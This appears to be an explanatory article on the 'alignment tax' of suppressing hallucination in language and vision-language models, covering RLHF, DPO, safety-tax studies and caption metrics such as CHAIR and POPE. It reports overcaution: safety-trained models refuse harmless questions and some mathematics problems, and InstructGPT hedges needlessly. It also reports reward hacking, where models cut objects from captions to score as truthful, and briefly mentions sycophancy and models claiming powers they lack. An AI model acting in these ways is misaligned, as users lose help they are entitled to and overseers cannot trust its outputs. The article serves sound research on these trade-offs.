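# The alignment tax of suppressing hallucination in language and vision-language models

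## What an alignment tax is and what counts as a hallucination

In work on language models, a hallucination is output that a model states as fact but that the input or reliable sources do not support. An alignment tax is the ability or usefulness a model loses when developers change it to behave better in some respect. Suppressing hallucination can impose such a tax because a model that makes fewer statements will usually make fewer false ones, but it may also be less useful.

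Image captioning offers a well-measured case. LLaVA-1.5-7B is an open vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text. Researchers trained a version of it, RLAIF-V, further with feedback from other AI models so that its captions would contain fewer invented objects. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less*, had both versions describe the same 500 photographs in detail. The share of object mentions that referred to something absent from the picture fell from 14.4 per cent in the original model's captions to 3.4 per cent in RLAIF-V's. Coverage, the share of the objects present that the captions name, also fell, from 80.5 to 68.4 per cent. RLAIF-V's captions averaged 93 words, against 90 for the original model, but named about two kinds of object per picture instead of three.

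The captions alone do not establish whether the retrained model has lost some of its ability to recognise objects. It may recognise a handbag but leave it out of the caption, or it may no longer recognise the handbag, and these two faults need different repairs.

### Kinds of hallucination

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe hallucinated text as fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by external evidence. Their survey describes two overlapping ways to classify hallucinations. The older scheme compares the output with a source, such as a document the model has to summarise. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones add something it does not contain. The newer scheme separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the user's instructions, the supplied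 context and the answer's own logic. For example, the claim that Sarah Collins travelled to Mars is a factuality error. Dating the Mona Lisa to the 17th century is a faithfulness error if the supplied passage names Leonardo da Vinci as its painter.

Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds a completion date for the manuscript, which the reference text doesn't give. The date counts as an error in a summary, where the reader wants only what the document contains, but it may be welcome in an answer to an open question. A method that suppresses everything beyond the source will therefore also suppress some correct information, and on certain tasks its designers intend this.

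Vision-language models can contradict or embellish an image in the same way. The best-studied form is object hallucination, which means naming something that is not in the image. Researchers can count it automatically because collections such as COCO, a standard set of annotated photographs, list the objects in each picture. This count leaves out wrong colours, actions and spatial relations. The hallucination rate also depends on whether repeated mentions are counted. The original LLaVA model's rate of 14.4 per cent is a share of all object mentions, including repeats. When Lee counted each kind of object once per caption, the rate for the same captions was 26.4 per cent.

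### Where the phrase comes from

The idea of an alignment tax began as an argument that alignment adds time to a project. In a page titled *aligning adds time*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas and computing resources, one building an aligned advanced AI and the other taking every shortcut. He expected the aligned project to take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He drew analogies from engineering, including space probes that nobody can repair after launch. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* dates the page to February 2017.

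Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is competent. On the Alignment Forum, markovial's *Alignment Tax* uses the term broadly to include developer time, extra computation and reduced performance. On that account, there would be no reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax were zero, and a maximal tax would leave an aligned system with no useful performance.

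Researchers began measuring the alignment tax with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that training GPT-3 in this way lowered its scores on some tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation, and called this an alignment tax. The paper also used the phrase for any additional burden of aligning a model, and warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. The additional computation was small, since the final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3.

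A benchmark score can miss a loss of helpfulness. When asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspected that such hedging arose partly because they had told their human raters to reward epistemic humility. The user got a worse answer, even though the model may have had the information to give a better one.

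For the narrower sense, lost performance, there is a simple formula. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, take a set of general benchmarks unrelated to the alignment training, put each score on a scale from 0 to 1, and average them:

$$\text{tax} = C(\text{starting model}) - C(\text{changed model})$$

Here C is the average score. If C falls from 0.60 to 0.58, the tax is two percentage points. A negative tax means the average score rose.

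The measured tax depends on choices the formula leaves open. Averaging scores across tasks can hide a loss in translation behind a gain in mathematics. The choice of baseline also matters. Ouyang and colleagues measured InstructGPT's regressions against GPT-3 before any instruction training, whereas *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a baseline model already trained to follow instructions, so its figures exclude any ability lost in that earlier step. If a benchmark marks "I don't know" as wrong, a model that has only become more cautious will also show a tax.

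Some recent work instead uses the phrase for damage that alignment training does to truthfulness. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, uses "Alignment Tax" for the co-occurrence of untruthfulness and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The evidence for a causal link is weak. A single judge rated both qualities in one pass with no independent fact check, and 94 per cent of the responses received the lowest score on the truthfulness scale, so the reported correlation of 0.40 depends on the remaining 6 per cent. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) describes a related effect, in which models trained to help people in distress sometimes claim powers to act that they do not have. It attributes this to training that instils a general pressure to help but teaches models only in certain settings what to do when they cannot act.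 In these cases helpfulness training is the suspected cause of hallucination, and the loss runs in the opposite direction from the one in Lee's captions.

### How a model chooses words and how training changes the choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then either picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The vocabulary includes a special end-of-text token, which can be selected at any step in the same way as any other token, and the model stops writing when it is.

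Pre-training sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. This favours plausible continuations, and a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) attributes hallucination to models giving high probability to unsupported or false claims.

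Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set of examples. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues began with answers people had written to about 13,000 prompts. They then asked raters to rank between four and nine model outputs for each prompt, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its last stage is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just produced rather than from a fixed set collected earlier.

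Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase whatever the reward measures. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) points out that a model can raise the obvious reward for truthful captions, one minus the share of named objects that are invented, by naming fewer objects. *SARGO* (2026) reports an example with the model Qwen3-VL-4B. SARGO's full reward credits both coverage and accuracy. When the researchers removed one of the reward's conditions, the share of invented objects fell from 3.9 to 1.7 per cent, but coverage fell from 76.2 to 58.0 per cent and the answers became extremely short.

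To stop the model from drifting too far in search of reward, developers usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a prompt x and an answer y, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the plain reward r with

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_start is the probability under the model from which reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was, the deduction is about 2.3β. The penalty acts on the probabilities of answers to the training prompts. It contains no term for translation or arithmetic, and protects such abilities only indirectly.

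Preference optimisation reaches a similar end with less machinery. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected one y_l. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, the training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

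where π_ref is the starting model and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin m grows as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the difference counts, so the loss can improve while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one falls further.

The loss also never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the margin wider, however wide it already is. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) attributes falsehoods to which models assign a probability of 0.95 or more to this pressure, together with raters' preference for assertive answers. Capping the margin removed up to 850 of these confident errors across 22,267 queries, a 35.3 per cent reduction, which is fair evidence that the pressure contributes to them.

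A vision-language model adds an image encoder and a projector to a language model. The encoder divides the picture into patches and turns them into lists of numbers that represent their visual content. The projector, usually a small network, converts these lists into the format the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the converted patches with the prompt and generates its answer one token at a time, as usual. Patterns learned from text still influence the answer, so a model that has mentioned a table in a caption may add a chair with little evidence from the image. Training can change any of the three parts, and a loss of capability may arise in any of them.

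### Withheld content, lost ability and measurement artefacts

A drop in coverage or in a benchmark score can come from withheld content, a lost ability or a measurement artefact. Withheld content is material the model could still produce correctly but omits, hedges on or refuses to give. A lost ability is one the model no longer has, however the user words the request. A measurement artefact is a change in score that comes from how the benchmark counts answers or where it sets the boundary between them, with no change in the competence it is meant to measure. One training run can produce all three. A new prompt or a lower threshold for answering may bring back withheld content, but restoring a lost ability requires further training or a return to the earlier model.

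Lee tested each possibility further on the retrained LLaVA model. If the model were simply stopping too soon, longer captions should restore the missing objects. Lee lengthened the captions by making the end-of-text token less likely, but this recovered only 2 per cent of the lost coverage because nearly all the added mentions repeated objects already named. Early stopping is therefore a poor explanation for the omissions. Lee also found no evidence of a general loss of ability, and detected no significant change on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images.

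The retrained model scored 3.4 to 5.6 points lower on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. But when Lee adjusted only the original model's threshold for answering yes, so that it said yes as often as the retrained model, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of the retrained model's on every part of the test. Most of the drop therefore comes from a change in that threshold, and the retrained model seems to distinguish present from absent objects about as well as before. This makes withholding the more likely explanation for the thinner captions, but doesn't prove it, because POPE uses a fixed set of questions that don't cover the particular objects each caption left out.

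## What general preference and safety training costs in ability

Training a model to hallucinate less is one case of training it to avoid output that people dislike or that could cause harm. Researchers have studied the side effects of this broader training with standard tests of translation, reading and reasoning, and report losses of about a tenth of a point to almost forty points. The choice of training examples and the amount of training account for much of that range.

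### Preference training and forgetting

An early systematic study was *Speciality vs Generality* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023), later expanded and retitled *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. The researchers taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, then ran ten rounds of a simple form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. As the reward rose, scores in translation and reading comprehension fell. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

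The usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores many skills in the same weights, so changing those weights to learn a new task can damage old skills. Forgetting can happen even when the training suppresses nothing. Lin and colleagues also trained Galactica, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model for science, on multiple-choice medical questions. It improved at those questions but became markedly worse at following general instructions. It tended to forget more on tasks that were less similar to the medical questions.

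Most remedies for forgetting keep the model close to its starting point, which also limits how much reward it can gain. The simplest is to stop training early and forgo the reward from later rounds. Others penalise changes to the model's weights or outputs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When Lin and colleagues applied LoRA to only one type of layer, only the largest version they tried reached a reasonable reward.

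They tested the KL penalty in separate runs with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat but lowered the final reward. With a very weak penalty, training collapsed before reaching its best reward. One sign of collapse was that the model suddenly refused to answer prompts or wrote incomplete sentences.

Another remedy, experience replay, mixes some of the pre-training text into the new training. Lin and colleagues used up to four times as much old text as new. Even so, replay beat their preferred method only on reading comprehension and did worse on common sense and translation. The replayed text was only slightly more than 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pre-training set, so it probably contained few examples of many skills.

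Their preferred method was weight averaging, which needs no further training. It blends each weight of the trained model, θ, with the corresponding weight of the model before reinforcement learning, θ₀:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0$$

Moving α towards 0 restores more of the old abilities but usually loses more of the reward. Of the remedies compared, averaging gave the best trade-off. Averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers improved both the reward and the test scores. A suggested explanation is that early layers handle features that all tasks need, such as word representations, so the two versions of those layers complement each other.

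Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version of averaging that uses a different ratio for each of three blocks of layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, it raised the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4's own from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent, so averaging did not reduce measured alignment in this case. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2, while common sense barely changed. The comparison omits Zephyr's scores before preference training, so it doesn't show how much of the lost ability averaging restored. Lin and colleagues say that some of the tax remains. They recommend a ratio of 0.2, but their formulas are inconsistent about which of the two models receives that weight.

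### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, can lose more ability from safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified version of how companies make these models, in which developers first train an ordinary chat model to reason, then train it for safety on examples of harmful questions and suitable refusals.

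The researchers started with s1.1-32B, which had already completed the reasoning stage, and trained it for five passes on 1,000 safety examples. They compared two kinds of example. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain, from earlier work, contains long chains of reasoning about each request, written by a DeepSeek reasoning model.

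The ability tests were AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). For the safety test, the model received 1,000 harmful questions and a moderation model counted the harmful answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
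| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but erased all its gains from reasoning training, leaving it below the chat model it came from. The training run took about ten minutes on eight GPUs. SafeChain lowered scores by far less, 7.1 points on average, but also improved safety less. Part of that drop is uncertain, because the ten-point fall on AIME24 is only three problems. The fall on MATH500, 21 problems out of 500, is better evidence of a real effect. The original SafeChain work reported that the data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues did not find this.

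They named this loss the safety tax and concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable. But in one of their own results, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of another reasoning model, LIMO32B, by 8.1 points, while the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. LIMO32B lost ability without becoming safer, so the loss cannot simply result from refusing harmful requests.

### What causes the loss

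Forgetting can explain why safety training damages mathematical ability, but not why 1,000 examples of one kind do much more damage than 1,000 of another. One possible reason is that short refusals train the model to cut its reasoning short. Every DirectRefusal example trains the model to write a few stock sentences and then an answer, and it may carry that habit over to mathematics problems that need several hundred words of working.

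Another possible cause of the damage is training on text unlike the model's own. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's GPQA score by only one point, and DeepSeek32B is related to the model that wrote the SafeChain examples. Huang and colleagues therefore suggested that familiar-looking data might do less harm. But DeepSeek32B also gained less safety from SafeChain than s1.1-32B did, so the small drop may only mean that the training changed it less.

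Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before safety training, they had the model rewrite each training example's reasoning and answer in its own words. They kept the original if the rewritten passage exceeded 5,000 tokens or contained comments about the rewriting task. They then trained the model on the resulting examples in the usual way. They used three safety datasets and s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3 per cent of harmful requests.

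| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered about three-quarters of the loss, compared with nearly three-fifths for R1-ACT and only a fifth for STAR-1. On s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal recovered about three-fifths of a 21-point loss, but the model's resistance to one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safety training) fell from 91.6 to 82.0 per cent.

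These results show that the wording of the safety data matters a great deal, but not why. When a reasoning model rewrites a stock refusal in its own words, the text becomes more like what the model usually writes, and probably also longer and more varied. Either change could protect the model's reasoning. The recovery was small on STAR-1, whose examples already contain careful deliberation. That would fit the explanation that short templates cause the damage at least as well as the explanation that unfamiliar text does.

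Xie and colleagues also report a correlation between the model's accuracy on mathematics problems and how similar its solutions were to its earlier ones. As they added more unrewritten safety data, both fell, with accuracy dropping from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent. When they instead rewrote a growing share of a fixed set of 600 examples, both generally rose. But they measured similarity on the model's answers after training, not on the training data, and a model that replies to an equation with a refusal will score badly on both measures, whatever led it to refuse.

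Xie and colleagues found that the trained models relied heavily on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and attributed the low similarity scores to them. If these phrases also appear in answers to mathematics problems, some of the apparent loss of reasoning comes from models wrongly refusing to answer.

Safety training also made the models refuse harmless requests. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the original s1.1-7B refused none of them. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1 in its original wording, it refused about half. After training on R1-ACT, which teaches the model to judge whether a request is harmful before answering, it refused about 19 per cent. R1-ACT also caused one of the largest drops in reasoning, so a model's reasoning score is a poor guide to its over-refusal.

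Training on just ten examples from any of the three datasets was enough to make the model respond safely to between 88 and 98 per cent of harmful requests. The examples probably brought out a behaviour the model was already capable of, rather than teaching it what counts as harmful. This fits the shallow alignment hypothesis, the idea that some training changes refusals and response habits more readily than knowledge or reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, describes the hypothesis in these terms but cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that reasoning is untouched.

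### Reducing the loss

One result from Xie and colleagues suggests that developers can nearly eliminate this loss of ability in some settings by changing how they train. The researchers repeated the DirectRefusal experiment with a lower learning rate and QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. With the rewritten data, the model's safe responses rose from 38.3 to 98.7 per cent, and its reasoning average rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2. With the original data, the same procedure left the safety scores unchanged, which suggests that this training had almost no effect. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about rewriting, but the run with rewritten data shows that a model can become much safer without reasoning worse. Xie and colleagues did not report over-refusal for that run.

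Another approach is to choose better training data. Kim and colleagues looked for preference pairs that do unusual damage. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a public collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. For each pair, they calculated how much more probable, per token, the chosen answer was than the rejected one under the starting model. They sorted the pairs by the size of this gap, counting gaps in favour of the chosen answer more heavily, and trained a separate model on each fifth of the data.

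Training on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps lowered general ability by 0.08 points, while training on the fifth with the largest gaps lowered it by 3.48. Kim and colleagues argue that pairs at either extreme are poor examples. If the model already strongly prefers the chosen answer, further training changes its weights but teaches it little. If it strongly prefers the rejected answer, training has to overturn something it learned thoroughly.

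A large difference in length between the two answers was also harmful. The DPO margin adds up contributions from every token, and Kim and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$m = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

Here $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are the average changes in log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected answers, $\bar r$ is the mean of the two, Δℓ is the difference in length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length. When Δℓ is large, the length term can outweigh the term that reflects which answer is better. Training on the fifth of the data with the smallest length differences lowered performance by 0.38 points, compared with 2.19 for the fifth with the largest.

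Their selection method, BALIGN, combines these two measures with a third that favours pairs whose vocabulary differs from that of general-ability tests, and keeps the best 5 per cent of the data. Training Llama on all the harmlessness data lowered general ability by 5.42 points. The drop was 0.93 points with BALIGN's selection and 1.08 with a random 5 per cent, so most of the smaller loss came from training on less data. Selection made more difference to alignment, which improved by 10.8 points with BALIGN's selection, 7.0 with the random sample and 8.7 with the full set. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, selection did more to protect ability, which fell by 1.49 points with the full set, 0.70 with the random sample and 0.13 with BALIGN's selection.

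The alignment score here is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It does not measure how good the model's own answers are.

It is also possible to change the training step itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a reasoning model on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step they calculate a gradient for each goal, which gives the direction in which the weights should move. If the two directions conflict, they remove the part of the safety gradient, $g_s$, that opposes the reasoning gradient, $g_r$:

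$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose that reasoning improves when the weights move right and that the safety gradient points up and to the left. The method keeps the upward movement and drops the leftward one. For small steps, the corrected safety update cannot lower performance on the reasoning examples used to calculate $g_r$.

Sun and colleagues report better safety and less over-refusal with no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Results across such a wide range of sizes are strong evidence that the alignment tax on reasoning is avoidable. Their guarantee covers only the kinds of task in the reasoning data, mainly mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers, so it does not directly protect skills such as translation. Including reasoning tasks in safety training probably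 also helps preserve reasoning ability.

### When capability training affects safety

The evidence so far concerns how safety training affects ability. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), published by Amazon, tests the reverse, whether training a model to reason makes it less safe. Huang and colleagues had already found that reasoning training raised their main model's share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent.

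Cho and colleagues compared two ways of teaching reasoning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward of 1 if a program confirms that the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, minus a KL penalty. They tested each model on harmful prompts from five datasets before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 24.8 percentage points. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 3.2 points lower on average.

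They also offer a mathematical reason. Treat each answer as following one of a number of possible paths, r, each with a fixed chance $g(r)$ of earning the reward. The best policy under the KL penalty then gives each path the probability

$$p^*(r) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the path's probability in the starting model. Training makes successful paths more common and leaves the balance among equally successful ones unchanged. If success at the task is statistically independent of safety, the average level of safety stays the same. Independence is an assumption, and it is more plausible for a reward for correct arithmetic than for one that penalises factual errors, because refusing to answer is a sure way to avoid those.

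The average of −3.2 points hides differences between models. On the largest test set, of 1,000 prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell sharply in two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had answered 62.6 per cent of those prompts harmfully before training. In the other four models it rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points, with the largest rise, from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent, in the 32-billion-parameter model. Training on verifiable rewards did much less damage to safety than supervised fine-tuning, but it still made some models less safe.

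The 32-billion-parameter models also differed greatly in how much their reasoning improved. The model trained on verifiable rewards rose from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent on MATH500 and solved one more AIME24 problem out of 30. The two supervised models, which started from the same base, became less safe but improved far more, reaching over 91 per cent on MATH500 and over 50 per cent on AIME24. Some smaller models improved substantially with verifiable rewards. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 64.6 to 78.2 per cent on MATH500, while its harmful answers on the largest test set rose by 2.1 points. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal gains in reasoning, which Cho and colleagues did not do.

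Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Cho and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 77.2 per cent on MATH500, while Xie and colleagues measured the same model at 19.2 per cent. On AIME24, Huang and colleagues measured s1.1-32B at 40.0 per cent, Xie and colleagues at 26.7 per cent and Cho and colleagues at 53.3 per cent. These gaps are as large as many of the reported alignment taxes, even though each comparison used the same model. Prompts, length limits and answer-extraction software can all affect a score, so safety training that changes only the form of a model's answers could look like a loss of reasoning ability.

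## How to tell a model that says less from one that can do less

A lower hallucination rate can mean that a model is withholding content or that it has lost ability. To find out which, researchers also have to measure what the model still gets right, and sometimes what it can do when it has to answer.

### Counting objects in captions

The standard measure of object hallucination in captions is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. A program picks out the object words in a caption, matches synonyms to a fixed list of categories and compares the result with the objects that annotators marked in the photograph. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, give two versions:

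$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences naming an absent object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Researchers usually treat a long caption as one sentence, so CHAIR_s tends to rise with caption length. Neither version of CHAIR accounts for omissions, but coverage, which many papers call recall, does.

Suppose a photograph shows a person, a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a car, and a caption names the person, the dog, the frisbee and a chair. One of the four named objects, the chair, is absent, so CHAIR_i is 25 per cent. The caption names three of the five objects present, so coverage is 60 per cent. A caption that named only the person and the dog would have a perfect CHAIR_i of 0 per cent but coverage of 40 per cent.

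Both measures depend on the list of categories. COCO's labels cover 80 kinds of object, so a caption gets no credit for correctly mentioning a lamp post and no penalty for inventing one. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 160 categories and labelled each one as present or absent in every picture. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a hallucination rate of 15.1 per cent and coverage of 64.3 per cent under COCO's labels, compared with 11.8 and 50.5 per cent under the longer list.

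The longer list is also uncertain, because another AI model did most of the labelling. People checked 30 random labels per category and repeated the process until a sample contained no errors. Even a sample of 30 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of about 10 per cent in that category.

The AMBER benchmark has its own pictures and labels. One part scores captions for hallucination and coverage, and another consists of closed questions. In its captions of AMBER's pictures, Qwen2.5-VL had a hallucination rate of 4.9 per cent, a third of its rate on COCO, at almost the same coverage. Hallucination rates are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same pictures with the same labels.

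Some researchers also correct for length. Yu and colleagues tested DAC, a method that adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes. On LLaVA-1.5, it cut CHAIR_i from 13.3 to 7.3 per cent, but coverage fell from 80.6 to 72.0 per cent and the captions became about a tenth shorter. To check whether brevity explained the improvement, Yu and colleagues counted invented objects per 100 tokens, which fell from 1.12 to 0.58. Shorter captions therefore can't fully explain the improvement, but mentioning fewer objects in the same amount of text still might, as RLAIF-V's captions did in Lee's comparison.

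### A combined score for captions

Long and colleagues combine the two measurements in a caption score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage. With H for the hallucination rate and C for coverage, the score is

$$S = \frac{2(1-H)\,C}{(1-H)+C}$$

They count each kind of object once per caption and total the counts over all pictures before dividing. For Qwen2.5-VL on COCO, the calculation is

$$S = \frac{2 \times 0.849 \times 0.643}{0.849 + 0.643} = 0.732$$

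or 73.2 out of 100. Now imagine a version of the model trained so hard against invention that its hallucination rate drops to 4 per cent and its coverage to 35 per cent. Its score would be

$$S = \frac{2 \times 0.96 \times 0.35}{0.96 + 0.35} = 0.513$$

or 51.3. On CHAIR alone, the imagined model would look far better than the original. An ordinary average of accuracy and coverage would fall only from 74.6 to 65.5. The harmonic mean falls further because it stays closer to the smaller of the two numbers.

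The same formula is less favourable to DAC, which lowers LLaVA-1.5's score from 83.5 to 81.0. By this measure, the lost coverage slightly outweighs the reduction in invented objects. These figures are not comparable with those of Long and colleagues, who used different pictures and counted repeated mentions differently.

In the caption score, a small gain in coverage is also worth ((1 − H)/C)² times as much as an equal cut in the hallucination rate. This ratio is about 1.7 for Qwen2.5-VL, so its score could rise even if hallucination increased by 1.5 points for each extra point of coverage. A model with 25 per cent of its objects hallucinated and 75 per cent of those present covered would score 75.0, higher than the original. That might suit someone searching a photo archive, but not a blind user who relies on the description. Papers that use the caption score therefore need to report H and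 C as well.

### Yes-or-no questions about images

Direct questions can help show whether a model failed to recognise the objects missing from its captions or merely left them out. Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE) consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half are about objects in the picture, and the rest are about absent ones. One version of POPE uses absent objects selected at random, another uses the most common objects in the collection, and the third, called adversarial, uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The adversarial version is usually the hardest.

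Accuracy on POPE can hide a strong tendency to say yes or no. Because exactly half the correct answers are yes, the accuracy A and the share of yes answers Y together determine two more informative figures:

$$\text{present objects confirmed} = A + Y - \tfrac12, \qquad \text{absent objects confirmed} = Y - A + \tfrac12$$

The first two rows below give the results of applying these formulas to LLaVA-1.5-7B's results in Yin, Si and Wang (2025), *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. GQA is another collection of annotated images. The last row is for an invented model with the same accuracy as LLaVA on the COCO questions. All figures are percentages.

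| Model and questions | Accuracy | Yes answers | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO random | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA adversarial | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| Invented model, COCO random | 87.1 | 60.0 | 97.1 | 22.9 |

On the COCO questions, LLaVA rarely confirms an absent object but misses nearly a quarter of those present. The invented model would be just as accurate while confirming absent objects eleven times as often. It would also score higher on F1, which papers often report for POPE, at 88.3 against 85.5, because F1 counts correct yes answers but not correct no answers. Papers should therefore report the share of yes answers alongside POPE results. Yin and colleagues found that some methods of suppressing hallucination during generation gained accuracy largely by making the model say yes more often.

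Comparing two models at the same share of yes answers, as Lee did with RLAIF-V, removes the effect of a change in how often a model answers yes. Another test is to ask the retrained model about objects that its own captions omitted. If it confirms those objects without confirming more absent ones than it did before retraining, its captions are less detailed because it leaves out objects it can still recognize.

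Good answers to closed questions do not guarantee good captions. In tests by Long and colleagues, one method that edits a model's internal activations raised accuracy on AMBER's closed questions from 83.9 to 85.9 per cent but lowered AMBER's caption score from 76.5 to 47.7.

### Counting facts in long answers

FaithScore extends the count to colours, actions and relations. It uses a language model to split each answer into atomic facts, which are single statements such as "the dog is brown", and measures how far the picture supports them. Long and colleagues reported the average number of facts per answer alongside FaithScore. When they asked for detailed descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 41.6 facts. Two versions trained against hallucination with reinforcement learning had better FaithScores but averaged only 31.7 and 24.3 facts.

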